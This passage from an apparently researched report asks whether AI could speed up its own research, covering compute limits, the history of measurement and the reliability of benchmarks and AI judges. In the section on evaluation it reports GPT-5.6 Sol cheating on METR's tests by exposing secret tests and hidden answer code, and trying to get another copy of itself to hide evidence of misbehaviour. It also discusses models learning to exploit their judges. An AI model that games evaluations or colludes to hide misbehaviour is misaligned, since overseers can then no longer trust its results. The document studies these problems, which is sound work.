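where H is the number of human researchers, w their wage, r the price of compute and σ the elasticity. Suppose that wages double relative to the price of compute. With an elasticity of 2.58, a company would use six times as much compute per researcher, and with an elasticity of 0 it would change nothing.

Whitfill and Wu's main estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute was 2.58, which implies that labour could easily replace compute and that compute would not put a ceiling on progress. The estimate fell to −0.10 when they counted near-frontier experiments, meaning tests close in size to the largest models, instead of raw compute. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

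The two estimates differ because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. For example, if the price of compute falls by 30 per cent a year while the largest training runs grow fourfold, the cost of a full-size run rises 2.8-fold each year. Companies in the data spent a growing share of their money on compute. This looks like a switch to a cheaper input if researchers need raw compute, but if they need large experiments, the companies were paying more and more for something they could not replace.

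One result counts against the higher estimate. If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed the estimate, but it fell sharply. However, training run sizes, wages and compute budgets all rose together, so 27 observations can't separate their effects well.

The data on research compute were especially poor. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used one-third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took up 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, and final training runs only 10 per cent. An incorrect ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but changes in it would distort both, especially the lower one, because assuming a constant ratio implies that the number of near-frontier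 experiments a company could run never changed. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

### Improvements that need scale

Whether researchers need large experiments depends partly on whether the best ideas already look good in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) examines an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. By that estimate, a developer in 2023 needed only 1/22,000 as much compute as one in 2012 to reach the same performance.

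Researchers trained small language models and removed modern components one at a time. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together made the models only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network common before the Transformer.

In a comparison of LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, the Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a low level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolated to 2023 computing budgets, the gain from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers was 352-fold. A 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text gave a further 3.7-fold gain. Multiplied together with smaller improvements, these gave a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings. The Transformer and the 2022 correction accounted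 for 10.3 of those doublings, or 88 per cent.

Both improvements are worth more at larger scales, so part of what looked like a steady flow of better ideas was growth in compute. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. The efficiency of recent Transformers rises by 63 per cent a year as they get larger when the baseline is an LSTM, but their advantage stays constant at twofold when it is a standard Transformer. If compute stopped growing, AI researchers would no longer get the gains that come from using old ideas at larger scales.

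Small experiments might still reveal the ideas themselves. The Transformer was already several times as efficient as an LSTM in the smallest tests, so a small experiment could have identified it, though not how valuable it would become. But the 2022 correction made little difference at the sizes earlier researchers had tested. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* summarises separate research at the University of Chicago's XLab, which found that the improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and confirm.

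The figure of 352 is extrapolated across several orders of magnitude of compute from models with at most 29 million parameters, so a small error in the slope would change it greatly. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on better training data, and their analysis stops at 2023, before reasoning models became common.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that algorithmic progress has favoured large models, but offer another explanation, that developers expected more compute every year and so had little reason to look for methods that work well on a fixed amount. A laboratory that could not get more compute might find such methods, as some academic groups already do. The historical record cannot show how many exist, because the richest laboratories have not needed to look for them.

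### Could software alone be enough?

Forethought's best argument is that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a laboratory halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, it can run twice as many experiments on such models with the same computers. The number of experiments then grows along with the amount of labour, and the fixed number of computers matters much less.

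The argument works only if researchers can keep learning from models of the same quality. If they must always test ideas on models close to the best available, those tests use up the compute saved. Forethought answers that algorithmic progress did not slow down over the past decade, even though the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute and the world could therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments. Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken this answer, because growth in compute may have raised the measured rate of progress even if researchers were finding fewer new ideas.

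Forethought also objects to using estimates from other industries. These estimates usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while AI could increase research labour by many orders of magnitude. They also cover larger workforces but not cleverer ones. In a survey Forethought cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Companies also get better at using a new mix of inputs over time, and fast AI systems might reorganise a laboratory in weeks.

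These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but they don't supply a better one. Forethought also claims that compute would hardly slow the early stages, because elasticities of 0.83 and 1 give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But by the formula, when labour has grown only 1,000-fold, progress is already 10 times as fast with an elasticity of 0.83 and 32 times as fast with an elasticity of 1. Forethought itself gave a modest 10 to 40 per cent chance that, despite limited compute, software could produce the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

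A software-only loop can die out even without a ceiling. Ho and Whitfill measure returns to research effort as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research and nothing else limits it, progress accelerates when returns are above 1. Their estimates based on published papers are mostly above 1, while their estimate from OpenAI's staff and compute is about 0.96. But if compute makes up two-thirds of research effort and stays fixed, extra labour contributes only a third as much, so they divide the returns by three, which puts every central estimate below 1.

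That calculation assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, so compute never imposes a hard limit. It also holds the amount of compute fixed and ignores that better algorithms let experiments use less of it. If every gain in efficiency reduced the compute needed for useful experiments by the same proportion, there would be no reason to divide by three. The answer again depends on whether small experiments are good enough.

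Tests with research agents give some idea of what happens when labour and compute are badly matched. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gave agents much more powerful chips for the same research tasks. Their papers did not improve consistently, and an automated reviewer's average score for one agent fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper attributes this to the agents' poor experiment design. By contrast, *AIRA_2* (2026) tested a system designed to run many experiments at once, and its results on machine-learning competitions kept improving as it got more compute. With eight graphics chips, it could run about eight times as many experiments.

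The results are compatible if compute helps only researchers who know how to use it. More AI labour can also reach a limit. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which an agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model. It found cheap improvements at first, but hardly any more after spending a few thousand dollars. This was a single run, and a better agent might keep finding improvements for longer.

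### New calculations in 2026

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd applied the same reasoning to Anthropic in 2026. He accepted an outside estimate that AI had made the company's researchers about 1.6 times as productive, and calculated that overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast because research also needs compute. He also noted that the price of renting compute had risen by about 30 per cent in four months, after years of falling by about that much annually. The rise fits a shortage of compute, but paying customers compete for the same chips, so it doesn't prove that research is short of them.

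METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration, but this finding cannot show how fast Anthropic would have improved its models if its compute had stopped growing.

Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself. Their threshold was that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity by the time of Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain.

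Even the 9 per cent is probably too high, since people overestimate their own gains and labour is only part of research. But the gain per point has been rising, so an average over 16 points may understate what the latest models add.

The threshold could also be too low. It relies on an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach's results imply that algorithms for small models become only about 1.5 times as efficient each year. If that rate applied to a laboratory with fixed compute, the threshold would rise from 15 per cent to about 40 per cent. The 40 per cent figure would be too high if laboratories could find better methods for small models once they tried.

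Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, left the question more open in October. His model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it does per unit of compute. In his model, acceleration sustains itself only if both improve fast enough. If AI takes on more tasks without becoming more efficient, a fixed number of computers has to cover more work. Efficiency gains alone aren't enough either, because the tasks that people still have to do limit the pace of research.

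Acceleration occurred in 49 per cent of his simulations. Efficiency was usually the weaker condition, with estimated returns of 1.07 and a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The result depended more on the rate of efficiency progress than on all the other inputs combined. Acceleration occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth.

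For the 49 per cent figure, Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute they need to test ideas or train new models. The figure therefore doesn't estimate whether acceleration can survive a shortage of compute for experiments. Including those needs would lower it, but by how much depends on the elasticity that Whitfill and Wu could not determine.

According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), extra compute can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. Progress amplifies itself only if each gain makes later research more productive by enough to offset the rising difficulty of new discoveries. A shortage of computers could still weaken the loop by preventing a laboratory from testing its AI's ideas and using them in the next model.

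An experiment could provide better evidence than another model. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Only a company with very large computers could run such a test near the frontier. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheaper approach: asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

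### AI research that has to wait for physical things

AI would speed up only part of chip development. Suppose a new chip takes 18 months to design and 12 months to manufacture and test. If AI made the design instantaneous, the chip would take 12 months instead of 30, so development would be 2.5 times as fast. A mistake that appears only in the finished chip could add months for another round of manufacturing. New lithography machines or chip materials would probably take longer, because engineers have to build and test the equipment as well as the chip.

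Robotics has a similar limit, because a real robot can practise folding a shirt only as fast as the cloth allows. A company can collect 1,000 hours of practice in ten hours by running 100 robots, but somebody has to build and repair them. Simulation avoids some of these limits. In 2018 OpenAI trained a robotic hand to turn a block in simulation. The simulated hand got about 100 years of practice in 50 hours, and the skill carried over to a real hand. This works less well for tasks that are hard to simulate accurately, such as handling soft or wet materials.

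AI companies could improve language models for a long time without better robots, so slow progress in robotics need not hold back a software-only loop. But the models may still need practical experience that companies cannot simulate. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that AI would need real-world data to learn the skills of AI research itself, such as designing experiments and coordinating many projects. Others quoted there expect companies to solve the problem by paying for more data. That works only if the experience can come from many short tasks run at once, because spending more does not shorten a project that takes a year to produce a result.

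A company can also use its income from better AI to buy more compute, which helps it improve its AI further. This loop avoids the limits of fixed compute, but it requires building factories, power supplies and data centres, which takes time. Local opposition can delay these projects further or stop them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that at least 20 US data-centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

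## How each loop checks its own results

A new tool speeds up the loop only if it is better than the one before. Suppose a laboratory's tests show a 10 per cent improvement on each of ten turns of the loop. If the tests are right, the last tool is 2.6 times as good as the first. If half of each measured gain is an error, the last tool is only 1.6 times as good. Repeating the same tests won't reveal the difference.

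### Thermometers with no standard

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that every thermometer maker used his own standard, according to *Inventing Temperature*, NYU lecture notes on a book by the philosopher of science Hasok Chang. Thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed even if makers marked the level for melting ice as 0 and the level for boiling water as 100, then divided the tube evenly between them. When a mercury thermometer read 50, one filled with alcohol read 44 and one filled with water read 26.

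It was hard to find out which liquid measured temperature correctly. As Chang explains in The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, the obvious test is to plot the volume of mercury against the true temperature, but that requires a thermometer you already trust. A good theory of heat could predict how mercury expands, but nobody could develop such a theory without trustworthy thermometers.

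In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to get round this by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts and calculating the mixture's temperature. When the calculated temperature was 40 degrees, on a scale where water boils at 80, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2. De Luc concluded that mercury was best. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming, and John Dalton objected in 1808 that nobody had established this.

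Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers without relying on a theory of heat, requiring only that those of the same type agree with one another. According to NYU, his 1847 results ruled out mercury at high temperatures because the readings depended on the glass. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354°C and one made of crystal read 360.5°C. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C.

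This kind of agreement is necessary, but it does not prove that the readings are true. Near 320°C, a thermometer filled with a different gas read about 3 degrees lower than an air thermometer. Regnault's results discredited mercury thermometers at higher temperatures, but he still used them inside his own apparatus at moderate temperatures, where their errors were small.

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Scientists start with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to learn something, and then correct the standard. People first trusted simple devices that showed warming and cooling because the devices matched their sense of hot and cold. Later they trusted the devices more than their senses. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the water will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but the device gives a single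 reading.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that this circle need not be vicious, because each round makes theory and instruments fit each other better. Chang adds that a series of corrections can also lead to a dead end, as he thinks alchemy did. He also admits that he may see epistemic iteration everywhere because it is his own idea.

Regnault's results came 154 years after Halley's complaint. Physicists and engineers kept working in the meantime, because a rough thermometer was good enough for many purposes.

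### Known signals and independent instruments

Later instruments could be checked against better standards. Biologists first checked electron microscopes on objects they could also see with optical microscopes, then used the electron microscopes to see much finer detail. This involved some extrapolation, because an instrument that works on large objects may produce false images of small ones.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) lists other ways to make a result credible. Physicists can test a new spectrometer on hydrogen, whose spectrum they already know. They can also compare instruments that work on different principles. For example, several kinds of microscope show the same pattern of dense spots in cells, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they all produced the same false pattern. None of these checks guarantees a correct result, so physicists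 use as many as they conveniently can.

They also have to allow for the number of places they have looked. In the 1960s, particle physicists usually accepted a bump in a graph as a new particle if chance would produce one that large only 0.27 per cent of the time. But they plotted so many graphs each year that some chance bumps would pass this test, so they tightened the limit to 0.0064 per cent.

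Automated AI research has the same problem on a larger scale. If a system tests 10,000 ideas and only one works, the looser limit would let through about 27 useless ideas along with the good one, while the stricter limit would let through fewer than one on average. A laboratory that runs more experiments therefore needs stricter tests.

### Weber's gravitational waves

Sometimes scientists have neither a known signal nor an older instrument to compare with. In 1969 Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, announced that he had detected gravitational waves. His detectors were large aluminium bars with crystals attached that turned vibrations into electrical signals, and he looked for signals that appeared in two distant detectors at the same time. *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (Franklin, 2010) recounts that Weber's rate of detection was about 1,000 times what physicists expected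 from general relativity. Six other experiments detected no gravitational waves.

The sociologist Harry Collins, who began interviewing the physicists in 1972, argued that these failures could not settle the matter by themselves. To know whether gravitational waves were reaching the Earth, physicists needed a good detector. But they could judge a detector only by whether it gave the right result, and they disagreed about what that was. Collins called this the experimenter's regress. Feiten writes in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* that Weber criticised all six of the other experiments, and that some of Weber's critics found fault with five of them.

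Allan Franklin, a physicist and historian at the University of Colorado, thinks the evidence was enough. Weber's critics exchanged data and computer programs. They put pulses of known energy into their detectors and found them, while Weber's analysis method missed such pulses. The critics also tried his method on their own data and still found no waves.

Collins replies that this calibration assumed an electrical pulse at one end of a bar has the same effect as a wave that passes through the whole bar, which may not be true. In Collins's view, the argument ended because scientists agreed on which experiments to count as competent. According to Cardiff University's summary of his work, the physicist Richard Garwin played a large part in this. Garwin was the first to state in print, without hedging, that Weber was wrong, and others followed.

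Franklin has the better case, mainly because anyone could recognise Weber's mistake without knowing how often gravitational waves arrive. Weber reported simultaneous signals in two sets of data that had been recorded four hours apart, so his method would also find matches in noise. In such cases, physicists can break the regress by testing a method on data where it should find nothing.

By 1975 nearly all physicists had rejected Weber's claim, though he defended it until his death in 2000. In a joint 2016 paper, Franklin and Collins still disagreed about the case but accepted that scientific agreement always has a social component. Franklin cautions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the episode is not typical, because physicists can usually find a test signal that nobody disputes. Collins himself gives the example that a powerful laser works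 if it vaporises concrete.

In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, Collins (2018) counts about half a dozen later claims that also failed before LIGO detected gravitational waves in 2015. By then, LIGO's physicists had practised on false signals that colleagues secretly added to the data. These tests showed whether the whole team could recognise a wave, as well as whether the detector could register one.

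### Quick answers in AI research

AI researchers usually get a first result much faster. While a model trains, a computer continuously calculates its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word (or part of a word) that actually came next. If p is always 1/8, the loss is 2.08, and if it rises to 1/7, the loss falls to 1.95. Researchers can compare two training methods this way without asking anyone's opinion, but they can't tell from a lower loss whether the model has become better at research.

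Proofs can be checked even more reliably. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, but the program won't accept a bad argument, however well written it is. Chen and colleagues call checks with this kind of guarantee "verifiers" and all others "judges".

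Most claims in AI research are about more than a model's loss, and no proof checker can settle them. Researchers test these claims on benchmarks, which take minutes or hours to run. This is an advantage over Weber's field, where rejecting a false result took about six years. But the speed helps only while the benchmark still measures what it was designed to measure.

### Benchmarks that wear out

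Physical standards can wear out too. *Why be concerned about how an instrument is calibrated?*, in Rasch Measurement Transactions, includes a National Physical Laboratory warning that temperature standards can deteriorate "by the mere fact of being used". AI benchmarks wear out because their questions and answers spread across the internet and end up in training data, so a model can get a question right from memory.

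SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The AI system changes the code, and the benchmark runs tests to see if the change solves the problem. OpenAI helped create this version of SWE-bench in 2024, and companies then used it widely to compare their models.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability. Leading models had been trained on some of its problems. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

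That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. A model that wrote only correct code might therefore score no more than 84 per cent. To score higher, it would have to write the particular solution that the faulty tests expected, either by luck or by remembering the published answer. Above that level, a better score could mean more memorisation instead of more skill. OpenAI had chosen problems that models failed, so the share of faulty tests in the rest of the benchmark is probably much lower.

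The audit is also an example of Chang's iteration. Better models made the remaining failures easier to notice, and when researchers investigated them, many turned out to be faults in the test. But correcting a benchmark makes old results harder to use, because there is no way to convert the old score of a model that had memorised some of the old answers. Physicists could convert old readings when they revised their temperature scale in 1948, since 800°C on the 1927 scale was 800.4°C on the new one.

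### Eleven hours, 71 hours or more than 270

Unlike a thermometer, an AI agent can change its behaviour to suit a test and look for a way to pass without doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on its attempt to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

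METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed METR's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
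|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This makes sense for anyone who needs a model that follows instructions, but it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success may overstate the model's ability. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

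The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR does not consider any of the three robust. It instead relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. Physicists had similarly doubted Weber's results partly because they were so far from what theory predicted. Relying on prior expectations is reasonable when a measurement fails, but a forecaster cannot then use the conclusion as new evidence that the trend has continued.

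METR also depended on OpenAI for access and confidential information. OpenAI reviewed the report before publication and could have blocked conclusions that relied on private information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. Outsiders still have less information to check than Weber's critics, who could exchange their data and programs. Redactions in METR's later assessment of Anthropic caused the same problem.

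### AI systems as judges

AI could take over much of the checking as well. Agents could write new benchmark questions, repeat every experiment and review the results. If this worked and kept pace with the rest of the research, checking would not have to slow the loop down.

There is some evidence that language models can judge AI output. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues asked language models to choose the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with human experts more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another. But the judges tended to favour longer answers, and their choice could depend on which answer came first.

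GPT-4 and an early Claude model seemed to favour their own answers too, though Zheng and colleagues had too little data to be sure. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found stronger evidence in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They trained models to recognise their own summaries, and the better a model became at this, the more it favoured them.

The bias extends to similar models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. It also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. All three papers tested models that are now old, so the size of the bias may have changed.

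A constant bias would barely affect comparisons between models from the same company. If a judge gives every Claude model five extra points, the difference between two Claude models stays the same. But the extra points would distort comparisons between Claude and people, such as Anthropic's test in which one Claude model judged whether another had suggested a better next step than a human researcher. A bias that grows as new models come to resemble the judge would be worse, because the resulting rise in scores could be mistaken for progress.

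Shared mistakes also limit how much a laboratory gains from using several reviewers. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10 per cent of the errors in a set of papers. If their misses are unrelated, only 1 per cent of the errors get past both. If half of each reviewer's misses are errors that neither can recognise, more than 5 per cent get past both, and adding reviewers of the same kind cannot bring the figure below 5 per cent. For the same reason, different kinds of microscope are a better check than ten copies of one microscope.

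Judges also become less reliable when a laboratory trains models to please them. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large AI judge in place of human opinion and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Then they had a model write many answers and kept the one that a small judge scored highest. The improvement according to the large judge roughly followed

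improvement = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the small judge. Real quality rises until d reaches α/2β and then falls, and at α/β the whole improvement is gone. The small judge's own score continues to rise throughout, so a laboratory that looked only at that score would not know when to stop. Larger judges held up for longer. The large judge was itself only a substitute for people, but this let the researchers see the decline exactly.

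Chen and colleagues report that models trained on their own judgements learn to exploit those judgements. They consider a system that can rewrite its own definition of "better" the most consequential case, and they found very little research on such systems.

### Whether checking has to slow the loop

Independent checks of instrument results took years but also saved effort. Franklin quotes the argument in a 1978 review that the failure to confirm Weber's results showed the need for more sensitive detectors. If physicists had accepted his signal, they would have had less reason to build a detector as sensitive as LIGO.

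AI laboratories can copy some of these checks with little effort and without a perfect standard to start from. An agent can repeat an experiment with new code, or run a test on shuffled data to check that it finds nothing, as someone could have done with Weber's method. Researchers can plant errors in papers and count how many an AI judge catches, much as LIGO's physicists used false signals.

Evaluations are less reliable if the system being tested can recognise them. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the evaluation it was in. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour, so one copy may not be an independent check on another.

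METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was obvious enough for OpenAI to find. But it said it might worry more if future models seemed to misbehave less, because they might only have learned to avoid detection. This is a version of Collins's regress. To interpret a fall in detected cheating, researchers need to know how good their monitoring is, which requires knowing how much cheating actually occurred.

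Other checks will take longer as AI improves. To test whether a model can do a 270-hour task, someone has to devise the task and time a skilled person doing it, which takes almost seven weeks at 40 hours a week. A laboratory can run many of these attempts at once, but it can't shorten each one. By the task formula, if checks that AI cannot speed up make up 10 per cent of the work, research can go at most ten times as fast.

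Some improvements in AI are as easy to confirm as Collins's laser. A faster training program finishes sooner, and AlphaEvolve's better scheduling freed computers that Google could use for other work. It is much harder to confirm that a model has better research taste, or that an agent's answer to an open question is right. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, rejecting the agents' conclusions required the original researchers. In another survey of self-improving AI systems, Hao Wu, Fan Xu and colleagues (2026) name independent validation as one of the main constraints and find that no study has yet established self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

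## How fast each loop can turn, and what forecasts assume

The speed of a feedback loop depends on how much each turn improves the tool and on how long each turn takes, which is called the generation time. A tool that becomes ten times as good every 30 years improves by about 8 per cent a year, while one that becomes only 1.3 times as good every four months improves by about 120 per cent a year.

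The 8 per cent is realistic for at least one instrument. LIGO's second set of detectors began observing 13 years after the first and was three to five times as sensitive, an improvement of 9 to 13 per cent a year.

In the X-ray chain, the Bragg spectrometer came 18 years after Röntgen's tube. The betatron followed 27 years later, synchrotron light was first seen 7 years after that, the Tokyo storage ring came after another 27 years, and Stanford's X-ray laser after another 35. A different choice of machines would give different gaps, but these show no sign of shrinking, even though far more people and money went into the later machines. Any gain in speed from better tools was too small to offset the growing size and cost of each project.

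### When each turn is shorter than the last

AI research could behave differently if better AI shortens the next turn. Suppose that the first turn takes four months and every later turn takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. The total time in months is

4 + 3.2 + 2.56 + … = 4/(1 − 0.8) = 20

so infinitely many turns fit into 20 months. If each turn makes the AI 1.3 times as good, its performance becomes infinite by that date.

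If no turn can take less than one month, the turns reach this minimum after about 16 months. From then on, the AI becomes 1.3 times as good every month, or 23 times as good every year. That is extremely fast, but it is exponential growth, which never reaches infinity.

| Months since the start | Every turn takes 4 months | Turns shrink by 20 per cent, no floor | Turns shrink by 20 per cent, one-month floor |
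|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.2 times as good | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 18 | 2.9 | 14 | 11 |
| 24 | 4.8 | Infinite since month 20 | 51 |
| 36 | 11 | Infinite since month 20 | 1,190 |

The floor makes no difference during the first year, so a forecaster with only that year's data could not tell whether a floor existed.

### Ord on generation time

The philosopher Toby Ord made generation time the centre of his analysis in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which Forethought published in August. Economists usually describe the loop with an equation such as

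rate of improvement = kA^p

where A is the AI's capability and k and p are constants. If p is 1, A grows exponentially. If p is above 1, A becomes infinite on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. With p = 2, k = 1 and a starting capability of 1, this happens after one unit of time.

The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped to produce the next one. In practice, an improved model can help only once it exists. Suppose each turn takes one unit of time and adds A² to the AI's capability, A, which starts at 1. After one turn, when the continuous equation gives infinity, capability is 2. Over the next three turns it rises to 6, 42 and 1,806. This is faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite after any number of turns.

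Ord proves that a loop made of separate turns has a singularity only if it meets two conditions:

- The lengths of all the turns add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many turns fit into a limited time.
- The gains from all the turns add up to an infinite total.

A singularity requires both that the turns take a finite total time and that capability grow without bound. Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. If the nth turn takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, so there is no singularity even if every turn multiplies capability by a huge number. But if the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and a singularity occurs even if the nth turn adds only 1/n to capability.

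Ord thinks it very unlikely that turns can become arbitrarily short, and quite plausible that each turn would keep improving AI by a fixed proportion. AI progress would then go through four phases: exponential growth at the speed of human researchers, rising growth rates as AI shortens the turns, faster exponential growth once the turns reach their minimum length, and a levelling off as the technology approaches its limits. If each turn instead added a fixed amount, growth would be only linear once the turns reached their minimum length. If the proportion kept rising, growth would stay faster than exponential but never reach infinity.

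Nobody has measured the floor, so this is an argument about which outcomes are plausible. Whether growth is heading for infinity also matters less than it may seem, because hardly anyone who uses these equations expects it to get there. An AI that becomes 1,190 times as good in three years would already be alarming. Ord himself makes a similar point, that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, every year would bring a decade of progress.

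His results are more useful as a warning about data. An AI's growth rate could rise from 10 per cent a month to 20, then 30, and continue that pattern forever without a singularity, though many people would take those figures for the start of one. Epoch AI ran into this problem when it fitted eight kinds of curve to measures of AI progress, including one that reaches infinity in a finite time. On the three measures that showed acceleration, several different curves predicted later results well, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate.

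How fast progress appears to be also depends on the measure. Chess programs improve roughly linearly in Elo rating but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. METR's time horizon could even become infinite, but that would mean only that an AI could reliably complete the kinds of task in METR's test at any length. The AI might still be poor at skills the test doesn't cover.

### What could set the floor

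AI improves through several loops that take very different amounts of time to complete. Ord gives times ranging from seconds for changes to the software around a model, to months for better pretraining (the main stage of training on text), to decades for a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography. In the loop that produces new models, three steps could be hard to shorten.

**Training.** Suppose a turn of the loop takes 17 weeks, with eight for research, six for training and three for evaluation. If AI made the research instantaneous, the turn would still take nine weeks, only 1.9 times as fast. Better algorithms could also shorten the training, but companies have usually used such gains to train better models instead. The length of a training run is partly a choice, because if methods improve quickly enough, it becomes worthwhile to stop early and start again with the new ones.

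A laboratory can run many small tests at once, but some have to wait for the results of others. If a research project needs five experiments in sequence and each takes a week, the project takes five weeks no matter how many researchers and computers it has.

Evaluation can also slow the loop. Some tests of long tasks take weeks, and a company may decide to wait while people examine a model for dangerous behaviour. A two-week pause like OpenAI's in the summer of 2026 would lengthen a four-month turn by about 12 per cent, but a one-month turn by about 50 per cent. As turns get shorter, such pauses take up a larger share of each one, so companies and governments could end up setting the minimum length of a turn. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times.

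According to The Indian Express, METR's report on Anthropic lists three unreleased models whose training finished in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. The gaps between them are only one or two months. A turn of the loop could take much longer than that, because a company can start on its next model before the last one is finished. To measure a turn, METR would need to know when one model began to help with research and when a later model first benefited from that help.

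Burtsev shows mathematically how this delay limits acceleration. Suppose that each gain in capability leads, one development cycle later, to a gain R times as large. Even with unlimited research effort, the extra progress can grow at a rate of at most ln(R)/τ, where τ is the length of the cycle. If R is 2 and a cycle takes half a year, which Burtsev chose as a plausible value but did not measure, the extra progress can grow at most fourfold a year. Halving the cycle raises this limit to sixteenfold. More staff or computers can't raise the limit unless they also shorten the cycle.

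### Agents that rewrite their own software

The shortest loops change only a model's scaffold, the ordinary software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory. An agent can rewrite its scaffold in minutes. Ord expects such loops to run out of improvements soon, because the scaffold is a small part of what makes an AI good at research.

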